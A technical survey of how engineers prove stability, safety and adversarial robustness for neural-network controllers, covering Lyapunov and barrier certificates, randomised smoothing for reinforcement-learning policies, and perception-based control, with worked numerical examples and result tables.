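Every proof about a closed loop depends on a model of the plant, and even a small difference in the model can reverse the result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved in 2026 that it meets the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates and found a violation with the same network and pendulum. Engineers therefore have to model the controller's timing as carefully as the physics.

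If the system's equations are unknown, engineers can learn a model and add a bound on its error. Wang and colleagues did this for the cart and pole, using 100 episodes of 30 steps each, and obtained a certificate almost as strong as with the true linear model. They estimated the error bound by refitting the model to resampled data. The true error probably lies within such a bound, but their procedure doesn't prove that it does.

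The proof also covers only the disturbances that the engineer included. Most ARCH-COMP benchmarks include an uncertain starting state but no attacker who falsifies the readings. The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot can usually choose among several accelerations, and the system must avoid a near-collision whatever the pilot chooses. The tools checked only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together at that moment. Even the three verified cases therefore don't cover every choice the pilot could make.

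A proof also holds only for the period it covers. Wang and colleagues noticed that many trained cart-pole controllers earned a perfect score in training episodes but became unstable in longer simulations, which a proof covering only the length of a training episode would not have revealed. To prove stability or safety for unlimited time, engineers need an invariant set or a suitable function, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function.

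## Computer proofs of stability and safety over unlimited time

A proof can cover unlimited time if it uses a quantity that falls at every step. If a step reduces this quantity no matter where in a region the step starts, every later step reduces it too. A verifier therefore has to check only one step, but from every state in the region.

### Functions that prove stability and safety

Let g(x) be the state that follows x while the controller is running, and let the target be x = 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

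V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for every state x in some region S that the loop never leaves. The constant κ lies between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the state converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges. S is the part of it that the proof covers.

The plant used earlier, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), has a limited region of attraction if its actuator has a limit. Suppose the controller is u = −1.1x, with u limited to the range −1 to 1. If |x| is at most about 0.91, the controller brings the state to zero in one step. For larger |x|, the input is at its limit, and a positive state x becomes 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 10. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states between −10 and 10.

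We can prove most of this with the function V(x) = x². At x = 9 the next state is 8.9, so V falls 2.2%, from 81 to 79.21. Closer to the target, it falls by a larger percentage. The condition therefore holds with κ = 0.02 whenever |x| is at most 9, and the state cannot leave this range because V never rises within it.

A barrier function proves safety without convergence. It is a function h that is negative at unsafe states and zero or positive at safe ones, and it satisfies

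h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

for every safe state x, with α between 0 and 1. The value of h may shrink towards zero but can never become negative. In continuous time, h may fall at a rate of at most αh, as Li and colleagues write in their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN. Suppose the example plant has no actuator limit and the controller is u = −2.1x. The state then jumps between x and −x forever, so no Lyapunov function exists. But h(x) = 25 − x² stays constant, which proves that a state that starts within 5 of the target never gets further away.

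### Training a controller together with its proof

For most nonlinear plants with neural controllers, nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train V and the controller together until the conditions hold on a sample of states. Then they search for a counterexample, a state where a condition fails, add it to the sample and retrain. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the whole region. Computer scientists call this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

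Earlier methods ran a slow solver in every round to find the counterexamples. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, instead used a fast gradient search, the kind attackers use to find harmful perturbations, and ran the verifier only after training. The search can miss counterexamples, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier would reject a result that still had any. They also chose formulas for V that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any network weights, so the verifier only has to prove that V decreases.

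A further difficulty is that verifiers work on boxes, while regions of attraction have other shapes. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box and then kept the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues require the following for every x in the box:

[V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box] or V(x) ≥ ρ

The proof then covers all states in the box with V(x) < ρ. In the example with the actuator limit, a box from −12 to 12 includes the state 10, which the controller cannot reduce, so the older requirement fails for every V. The new requirement holds with V(x) = x² and ρ = 81.

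The proved region can also extend into the corners of the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional plant whose state shrinks by 10% at each step. With V equal to the squared distance from the target, the older method certifies a circle covering 79% of a square box, while theirs certifies the whole square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill 8% of the box.

### Controllers that measure only part of the state

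Yang and colleagues also trained controllers that measure only part of the state. Each has an observer, which estimates the full state, as a Kalman filter does for a linear plant. At each step the observer predicts the next state with the plant's equations, and a neural network corrects the prediction according to the difference between the expected and the actual measurement. The Lyapunov function then has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables:

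| Plant | Controller's measurements | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Six laser distance readings | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum whose controller measured only its angle had a weak motor, which could hold it still only within about 19° of upright. The last row leaves out horizontal position because the drone's task was to fly at a constant height. Its certified region was small, since the drone had to start within 10 cm of the right height, with its height estimate off by at most 5 cm.

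These proofs assume that every measurement is correct. They allow the estimate to be wrong at the start, but they do not cover an attacker, who could keep it wrong by falsifying the laser readings.

These proofs also depend on correct software. Yang and colleagues found an error in the code that another team had released for a six-variable aircraft. The code was supposed to skip only states in which all six variables were close to zero, but it skipped every state in which any one of them was, which left out about 47% of the box. After the other team corrected the error, Yang and colleagues found that the code could not finish training on that aircraft.

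### Larger regions with Zubov's equation

Counterexamples show where a proposed proof fails but give little guidance on how far the region of attraction could extend. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, used a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the region exactly. For a plant in continuous time with ẋ = f(x), Zubov's function W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at its edge. It satisfies

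∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

where ∇W is the slope of W and Ψ is a function that is positive except at the target. For the one-dimensional plant ẋ = −x + x³, the solution is W(x) = x² with Ψ(x) = 2x². It reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, and the plant indeed converges to zero from every state between these points and from none outside them.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues fit V to this equation using states both inside the current estimate of the region and near its edge. They start with a small box and regularly enlarge it to include the furthest states that converging runs reach. The second stage removes counterexamples as before. The proof leaves out a core around the target, less than 0.1% of the region by volume, and shows that the state enters the core and stays there.

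The table gives average volumes over five training runs. Volumes in different rows have different units, and the earlier methods worked in discrete time:

| Plant | State variables | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof in 4 s |
| Vehicle with a wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof in 4 s |
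| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof in 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Attack search found no violation |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs converged |

For the drone in a vertical plane, the region's volume grew by a factor of about 150,000, but this is equivalent to making the region 7.3 times as wide in each of six dimensions. Li and colleagues also proved that this drone's state never leaves a smaller set inside the region, and the proof took 58 hours.

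For the drone in three dimensions, more than a million simulated runs all converged. If the starting states were a fair random sample, the share of failing states is probably below three in a million. This is limited evidence of stability, because longer attack searches often still found states where V did not decrease. In every training run on the cart and the smaller drone, controllers that had completed only the first stage passed the simulation test but failed the attack search.

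Li and colleagues also found that the guarantees of two earlier methods were unsound. Some of those methods' controllers did not output the action that holds the plant still at the target, so the loop could not have converged there. In one case, the controller output 0.37 when the correct action was 0.

### Proofs that withstand disturbances

All the proofs so far assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, add an attacker who can shift every next state by up to δ. Their controllers have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, and one function V proves both. Without the attacker, it must satisfy

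V(x) ≤ β at every starting state

V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state, where α > β

V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β

V starts at β or below and keeps falling, so the state can never become unsafe. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall by ε forever, and the state must reach the goal.

In the example with the actuator limit, suppose the state starts within 4 of the target, is unsafe at a distance of 5 or more, and reaches the goal when |x| is at most 1. With V(x) = |x|, β is 4 and α is 5. The smallest decrease occurs at x = 4, where the next state is 3.4, so ε is 0.6. The state therefore reaches the goal in at most (4 − 1)/0.6 = 5 steps.

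To allow for the attacker, Wang and colleagues strengthen the third condition. V must now fall by a positive amount for every state y that the attacker could cause:

V(x) − V(y) > 0 for every y within δ of g(x)

A Lipschitz constant makes this easy to check. If V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, then V(y) is at most Lδ higher than V(g(x)). So if V decreases by ε without an attacker, it still decreases by at least ε − Lδ with one, and the proof holds for any δ below ε/L. In the example, L is 1, so the controller tolerates any δ below 0.6. At δ = 0.6, the attacker can push the state from 3.4 back to 4 at every step, so the limit is exact in this example.

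Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training for this. One uses a gradient search to find the worst y near each next state. Another requires an extra decrease of Lδ at every training state. The third caps L itself by limiting the product of the spectral norms of V's weight matrices, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In each case a verifier then finds the largest δ for which it can prove the strengthened condition. The certified values below are averages over five training runs, and the success rates are averages over two trained models, each tested from 10,000 starting states:

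| Training method | Pendulum: certified δ | Pendulum: success under attack, δ = 0.01 | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success under attack, δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 39% | 0.0086 | 41% |
| Search for the worst y | 0.0081 | 89% | 0.0124 | 51% |
| Extra decrease of Lδ | 0.0062 | 69% | 0.0154 | 100% |
| Cap on L | 0.0072 | 70% | 0.0163 | 100% |

The pendulum must get close to upright, and in the docking task one spacecraft must get close to another in two dimensions. With a δ of 0.0081, the attacker can shift the pendulum's angle by almost half a degree every 0.05 seconds.

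The paper's summary reports certified bounds up to 4.6 times larger and success rates up to 2.4 times higher. The first figure comes from an experiment in which the pendulum's bound rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084, an increase of 460%. In the five repeated runs, the ordinary bound was much higher, and the best method only about doubled it. The second figure is the rise from 41% to 100% in docking.

The formula ε/L is conservative. In docking, with V's Lipschitz constant capped at 1 in the ℓ2 norm, it guarantees a δ of only 0.005 in the ℓ∞ norm, about a third of what the verifier proved directly. The cap seems to help mainly by making V smoother. But the cap cannot be arbitrarily tight, and training with a cap of 0.8 did not finish within 12 hours.

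Random noise was again a weak test. With random shifts of up to 0.05, every controller reached the goal in every run, including the ordinary pendulum controller, which failed in 61% of runs under adversarial shifts a fifth as large. Wang and colleagues' attacker looks only one step ahead and picks the shift that most increases the controller's own V. An attacker that planned further ahead might lower all the success rates, though it could not make a controller fail using shifts within its certified δ.

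The proof ends when the state reaches the goal. To cover an attack that never stops, the tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a condition under which the state remains in a region forever:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v, with v ≤ κρ

Here v is the most that a disturbance can add to V in one step. Even at the edge of the region, where V = ρ, the controller reduces V by at least as much as the attacker increases it. A larger certified region can tolerate smaller disturbances than a smaller one. In the example with V(x) = |x|, a region that extends to 4 withstands shifts of up to 0.6, while one that extends to 9 withstands only 0.1.

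### False observations and Lipschitz-bounded controllers

Wang and colleagues model an attacker who changes the true state, which the controller then observes correctly. They leave false observations to future work. A false observation affects the plant through the controller, so a proof must also bound how strongly the controller reacts to it.

If a reading is wrong by at most e, and the controller has a Lipschitz constant K, its action changes by at most Ke. If the plant magnifies a change of action by at most M, the next state changes by at most MKe. A proof that tolerates any shift of size δ therefore also covers false readings as long as

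MKe ≤ δ

In the example M is 1 and K is 1.1, so a proof for shifts of 0.5 covers reading errors of up to 0.45. A verifier could also check the decrease for every pair of a true state and an allowed false reading. This avoids the loss of precision from Lipschitz constants, but roughly doubles the number of variables.

An engineer can, for example, keep a controller's K small by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer magnifies a change, and multiplying the final output by the desired K. With ReLU neurons, the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, whatever happens in training. The engineer can also use this bound in the small-gain theorem.

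The product of the spectral norms can overstate a network's sensitivity. For the two-neuron controller ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the product is √2 × √2 = 2, but the action never changes by more than the reading does. A limit based on this product may therefore make a controller weaker than necessary.

The smallest workable K is not the most robust choice either, as the first example of false readings showed. An engineer has to choose K based on the whole loop, including how quickly the plant recovers.

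### Certificates learned from recorded runs

A verifier needs the plant's equations. If these are unknown, researchers can instead fit V to recorded runs and estimate how often it will fail on new ones. Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied how much more data this takes if V must also hold when an attacker disturbs the plant (*Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, 2021).

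Zhang and colleagues consider a V that meets the decrease condition, with a small margin, along all n recorded runs. The error is the probability that V breaks the condition somewhere along a new run from a random starting state. Without an attacker, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V. They prove that it shrinks at the same rate with an attacker if runs from different starting states converge exponentially and the attacker is not too strong. In their bound, the attacker adds a term of order 1/√n to one of order √(k/n). For a V with 10,000 parameters, the added term is about a hundredth of the other, apart from constants that depend on the plant.

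The limit on the attacker's strength is necessary. For example, if the plant is ẋ = −ρx and the attacker may add εx, the system becomes ẋ = −(ρ − ε)x. When ε exceeds ρ, the state grows exponentially, so no certificate can exist.

Accounting for an attacker takes little extra data, but Zhang and colleagues note that a high-dimensional plant needs tens of thousands of runs to bring the error below 1% even without one. Their test used 1,000 runs of a damped pendulum that settles without any controller. They trained an ordinary V on undisturbed runs and a robust V on disturbed ones, then tested both on 1,000 new starting states with four kinds of change, including a pendulum 10% longer and heavier. At the decrease rate used in training, the ordinary V failed on every changed run, while the robust V succeeded on all of them.

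The guarantee is statistical and applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the data. An attacker who can choose the starting state could look for the rare states where V fails. The theory also assumes that training uses the worst disturbance within the budget, but the experiment approximated it with a disturbance that always pushes in the direction that raises V fastest.

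### Why the proofs cover only small systems

The number of boxes a verifier must check can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the verifier must divide each axis into ten pieces, two variables require 100 boxes, six require a million and twelve require a trillion. In Li and colleagues' experiments, verification time rose from about 4 seconds for two variables to 21 hours for four. An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and 11 hours for the plants with two variables and gave no answer for the cart and pole.

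Continuous time makes the problem harder because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the plant's rate of change, and linear bounds on a product are loose. This may partly explain why the cart and pole, with four variables, took far longer than Yang and colleagues' discrete-time drone, with six. Bounds must also be especially tight near the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero.

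The networks are also small. Yang and colleagues' drone controllers have two layers of eight neurons each. Including the verifier's bounds in the training objective can reduce the verifier's work, because training then favours controllers that are easy to verify. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, this made a controller for the drone in a vertical plane five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. That speedup is useful, but it would not offset the work added by even one extra variable if each variable multiplied the number of boxes by ten.

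## Statistical guarantees obtained by adding random noise

An engineer can also certify a controller without a verifier. The engineer runs it many times with random noise added to every observation, records the returns and calculates how far an attacker could lower them. The calculation works for a network of any size and doesn't use the plant's equations, but the guarantee is statistical and applies only when the controller runs with the noise.

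### Smoothing a single prediction

The method, called randomised smoothing, comes from work on image classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. They add independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the original network assigns most often across many noisy copies of the image.

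The noise hides small perturbations. Suppose the input is a single number and σ is 0.2. An attacker who adds 0.1 shifts the bell curve of noisy inputs by half a standard deviation, so the old and new curves still largely overlap. Whatever the network does with each input, the probabilities of its answers can't change much. If it gives an answer with probability p under noise alone, then under a perturbation of ℓ2 size d it still gives that answer with probability at least

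Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst case is a network that gives the answer only on one side of a flat boundary, with an attacker who pushes the input straight towards the other side. Normal noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the length d of the push matters, even with thousands of pixels. The answer remains the most likely one while its probability is above one half, which holds for any d below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this certified radius is 0.47.

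### Why the proof fails in a control loop

This proof requires the attacker to choose the perturbation without knowing the noise. In a control loop, the attacker chooses the second perturbation after the controller has acted on the first noisy observation, and that action may reveal something about the first noise value. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the attacker can tell whether the first noise value was positive. The attacker adds 0.3 to the second reading if it was and subtracts 0.3 if it was not. With σ = 0.2, the second reading then has a distribution with two humps, and the hump it will fall in can be predicted from the first reading. The proof does not apply because no fixed shift of the original bell curve produces this pattern.

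### The worst adaptive attacker

Kumar and colleagues proved that the formula still holds for a whole episode, with d replaced by the episode's ℓ2 budget B. The controller adds fresh noise at every step. The attacker may know all earlier states, actions and noise values, but not the noise the controller is about to add.

Their proof simplifies the attacker's strategy in stages. The attacker gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random, because some particular sequence of random choices does at least as much harm as the average, or by leaving part of the budget unspent. The proof then works back from the end of the episode. The direction of the last perturbation makes no difference to the worst case, so the attacker can always use the same direction and spend whatever budget remains. The last two perturbations then amount to a single fixed shift, whose length is the budget left before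 them. In the worst case, the attacker does just as much harm by spending all of that budget on the earlier of the two steps. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation.

A real attacker would usually do better to wait for a decisive moment. The theorem only says that no adaptive attacker, in any game, can lower the probability by more than an attacker on the first observation could in the worst possible game. If a controller achieves a return of at least r with probability p under noise alone, it therefore achieves it under attack with probability at least

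Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Budget B for the episode | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of reaching r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.25 |

Without further assumptions about the game, nobody can improve this bound. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the controller earns its reward only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who adds B to that number lowers the probability of success to exactly the guaranteed value.

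These budgets are small because they cover the whole episode. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows a perturbation of only 0.014 per step, while the noise in each reading has a standard deviation 14 times as large. The usual attacks on Atari games far exceed these budgets. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of 0.33, and doing so for 100 frames requires a budget of 3.3. To keep B/σ at 2, the engineer would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.65, which is more than the full range from black to white.

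### From recorded episodes to a certified return

The same formula bounds the average return if the engineer applies it to the probability of reaching each possible return. Suppose a controller under noise scores 100 in 90% of episodes, 50 in 9% and 0 in 1%, an average of 94.5. It scores at least 50 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.90. For B = σ, the formula lowers these probabilities to 0.91 and 0.61, so the average under attack is at least 50 × 0.91 + 50 × 0.61, or about 76.

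The engineer has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate and a confidence level of 95%, so the procedure produces an incorrect bound at most 5% of the time. The margin for sampling error limits what they can certify. One standard method subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from each observed success rate to get bounds that hold for all possible returns at once. With this method, even if the controller succeeds in all 10,000 episodes, the guaranteed success rate falls to one half at B = 2.2σ. For Cartpole, they calculated a separate interval for each of the 200 steps, which raises this value of B to about 3.1σ.

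### Certified returns and actual attacks

Kumar and colleagues compared their certificates with attacks on controllers trained and tested without noise. To save its budget, the attacker struck only when the controller's own value estimates suggested that a wrong action would be costly. The table shows whether the certified return of the noisy controller was higher than the return of the undefended one under attack:

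| Task | Length of an episode | Certified return higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Up to 200 steps | Yes, at larger budgets |
| Pong, one point | About 100 steps | Yes, at larger budgets |
| Freeway | 250 steps | No clear advantage reported |
| Mountain Car: drive up a hill | Up to 999 steps | No clear advantage reported |
| Pong, first to 21 points | Many rounds | No |

For Cartpole and one-point Pong, adding noise gives a provable benefit over the tested undefended controllers. The undefended Cartpole controller was much more vulnerable when it used its last five observations than when it used only the latest one. Five observations contain 20 numbers instead of four, and the latest observation is enough for the task, so the extra inputs mainly gave the attacker more to exploit.

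The certificate fails for a full game of Pong because the formula has to allow for a game in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. In Pong, however, each point is nearly independent of the last. Suppose a controller with σ = 0.2 wins each point with probability 0.99, whatever happened before, and the attacker has a budget of 0.2 for each of 25 points. If each point is certified separately, the guaranteed probability of winning it is 0.91. If the whole game is certified at once, the combined budget is 0.2 × √25 = 1, and the guaranteed probability of winning all 25 points is close to zero. An engineer who knows that a task consists of nearly independent parts should therefore try to certify each part separately.

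Kumar and colleagues also attacked the noise-smoothed controllers, which did much better than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the certificates understated the controllers' robustness or the attack was too weak. Smoothed controllers are hard to attack because they act on a single random sample at each step, while the attacker can only plan for the average. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) suggests that the early attacks were too weak. It reports that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of smoothed controllers, and it introduces a stronger attack. It also presents two new training methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, whose returns under the strongest attack were 2.52 and 1.80 times those of the best earlier smoothed controllers.

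### Certifying each action

Wu and colleagues apply smoothing to individual decisions. Their controller evaluates many noisy copies of each observation, averages the Q-values and picks the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no perturbation of ℓ2 size below

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

changes the action. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, this radius is 0.014. More noise increases the first factor but tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the controller. On Freeway, a RADIAL controller's certified radius peaked at about 1.6 with σ = 1. An SA-DQN controller's radius was still growing at σ = 4 and exceeded 2. For an ordinary DQN controller, the best σ was only about 0.1, and its radius stayed small.

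A certificate for each action does not weaken as the episode gets longer. If an attacker applies a perturbation of 1.2 at each of 200 steps, the total perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 17, which makes the formula for whole episodes useless unless the noise is very large, but the certificates for single actions can still hold at every step. Certifying each action takes more computation, however. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per decision, which took between 2 and 9 seconds, while the controllers of Kumar and colleagues need only one copy.

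In Pong, the certified radius grew as the ball approached the controller's paddle and dropped sharply when the ball left the screen. The decisions that mattered most were therefore the hardest to change. A proof that requires every action to stay the same fails on the others, so Wu and colleagues added a search that allows some actions to change. Starting from one state of a deterministic game, it follows every sequence of actions that the attacker could force and finds the lowest return. These are some of the certified returns for 200 steps of Freeway:

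| Controller | Perturbation size per step | Noise σ | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN with convex relaxation | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RADIAL | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |

A gradient attack lowered the return to exactly the certified value over a wide range of attack sizes, so those certificates could not have been higher. In Pong, the search gave useful results only for very small perturbations. In a simulated motorway task, the certified and attacked returns of some controllers differed noticeably.

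The search can take exponentially long. Some runs took four to five days, and for Cartpole and the motorway task Wu and colleagues covered only ten steps. The overall confidence also falls with each state the attacker can influence. They set the confidence to 95% for each state, which leaves about 60% overall for ten such states and 8% for fifty. More samples or a stricter level for each state would correct this, but would require more computation or reduce the radii.

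Wu and colleagues also calculated two bounds for whole episodes without a search. The first limits how fast the average return can fall as the perturbation grows. For the controller that averages 94.5 in the example above, it guarantees only about 15 at B = σ, compared with 76 from the formula of Kumar and colleagues. Wu and colleagues call this first bound too loose for practical use. The second bound applies to percentiles and guarantees that, at B = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns under noise alone. Their proof does not cover attackers who adapt, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues does, and it leads to the same percentile formula.

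### Reweighting the recorded episodes

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) calculate the lowest average return under attack without dividing the range of returns at thresholds. An attack makes some of the recorded episodes more likely and others less likely. They search all such changes, up to a limit set by the attacker's budget, for the one that gives the lowest average. This problem has infinitely many unknowns but is equivalent to a convex problem with only two. They choose these two numbers using 1,000 episodes, then use 10,000 new ones to calculate a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

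On Cartpole and Freeway, they report higher certified returns than the method of Kumar and colleagues at large budgets, though the difference was smaller when σ was larger. Any real advantage probably comes from how the methods handle a limited number of episodes, rather than from a better analysis of the attacker. In a one-step game whose return depends only on the first noisy number, an attacker can simultaneously lower the chance of reaching each possible return to the limit in the formula, so a method that knows only the distribution of returns cannot validly guarantee more than that.

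Mu and colleagues also certify returns when the attacker can change a limited number of actions instead of the observations. Their controller deliberately chooses a bad action with a fixed probability at each step, which hides the attacker's changes just as noise in the observations does. On Cartpole, raising this probability made the controller more robust to attack.

Their certificates for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of all absolute changes, add less. A perturbation's ℓ2 size never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so the formula of Kumar and colleagues already covers these attacks, and its guarantee can be much stronger. With p = 0.99 and a budget equal to σ, the formula guarantees 0.91, while the general limit behind the ℓ1 certificates guarantees only 0.61.

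### Risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the reweighting method to a measure that penalises them:

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below 0

R is the return and E is the average over episodes. For β close to zero, the measure is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose one controller always gets a return of 9, and another gets 10 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average return, 9.5, but at β = −0.6 the measure is 4.9 for the second controller and 9 for the first.

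The experiments covered Lunar Lander, Cartpole and a maintenance problem, and varied the β used in training separately from the β used for the certificate. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified values than ordinary training, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average. In Lunar Lander, the certified values rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

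The maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2, but waiting until the machine fails costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. Because the controller then repairs earlier, a false reading is less likely to delay the repair until the machine fails. Too much risk aversion, however, leads to unnecessary repairs.

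Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is probably harmless for their calculation, since Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker is the worst case. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) had already trained controllers to have larger certified radii when Li, Panda and Xiang described their work as the first attempt to improve certificates through training.

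### The price of the noise

A certificate holds only for a controller that runs with the noise, and the noise often makes the controller worse at its task. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies several agents that have to reach their goals without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 lowered their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The researchers therefore recommend using the controllers without smoothing, and treat the certificate only as a sign that training has made them less sensitive.

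Training can reduce this loss. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary DQN controllers for Freeway got worse quickly as the noise increased, while SA-DQN and RADIAL controllers kept their normal scores even at σ = 4. This is partly because their controllers average over many noisy copies. Mistakes also matter little in Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep moving forward, so a controller may need little information from the image. In Pong, which requires precise timing, the suitable range of σ was only about 0.01 to 0.03 for most controllers.

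If the recorded episodes come from a simulator, the certificate applies only to that simulator. The certificate is also valid only if the attacker cannot predict the noise, so it does not hold for a controller with a guessable random number generator.

A high certified return does not rule out a crash, but the formula applies to any event that can be checked at the end of an episode, so an engineer can also certify a limit on the crash rate. To guarantee a crash rate of at most 1% at B = σ, the rate under noise alone must be below about 0.044%. A test of 10,000 episodes establishes this with 95% confidence only if none ends in a crash. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would require about 139,000 episodes without a crash, which is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on a real machine.

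## Guarantees for controllers that rely on cameras

The controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks have at most 12 inputs, whereas a controller that takes a colour image has 3,072 inputs at 32 × 32 pixels and 1.44 million at 800 × 600. A verifier also needs an equation for every part of the control loop. Physics provides one for a car's motion, but nobody has a usable equation for the colour of every pixel at each position of the car, since the image also depends on the light, the weather and everything else in view. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) add that even a modest range of positions produces a wide range of images, which leads to loose bounds on the controller's actions.

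Some researchers train a network to stand in for the camera by generating an image from a state, so that a verifier can follow a set of states through the image, the controller and the plant. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Their stand-in also takes a few inputs for conditions such as lighting. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For 32 × 32 colour images, they verified 4,677 cells, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. This took 550 GPU-hours. The proof applies to the stand-in, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the stand-in to the camera. A stand-in trained on ordinary images also doesn't generate images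 of a road with an attacker's sticker on it.

### Treating the camera as an imperfect sensor

Most guarantees avoid modelling the images. The engineer splits the controller into a perception component, which estimates a few quantities such as the car's position, and a second component that acts on the estimates. If the estimates are never wrong by more than a known amount, the proof does not need to consider the images. It only has to handle false readings of a handful of numbers instead of thousands. The guarantee does not apply if the perception error exceeds the assumed bound.

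Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, based this bound on the distance to the training data. They assume a known linear plant and a perception component whose error is at most R₀ at the training points and grows by at most S per unit of distance from them. This creates a circular problem, because an error can push the car away from the training data, where the errors are larger. Let d be the car's largest distance from the training data, D the distance it would reach with perfect perception, and G the most that the loop magnifies a perception error. Then

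error ≤ R₀ + Sd and d ≤ D + G × error

If SG is below 1, the two inequalities together give

error ≤ (R₀ + SD)/(1 − SG)

The published theorem omits the S in front of D, but its proof leads to this version. With R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D = 0.5 m and G = 2, the error is at most 0.33 m and the car stays within 1.17 m of the training data. With G = 5, the inequalities no longer limit the error. A controller that reacts less to perception errors therefore also keeps those errors small. The growth rate S must hold everywhere the car can reach, so the engineer has to check that d stays within the range where S is valid.

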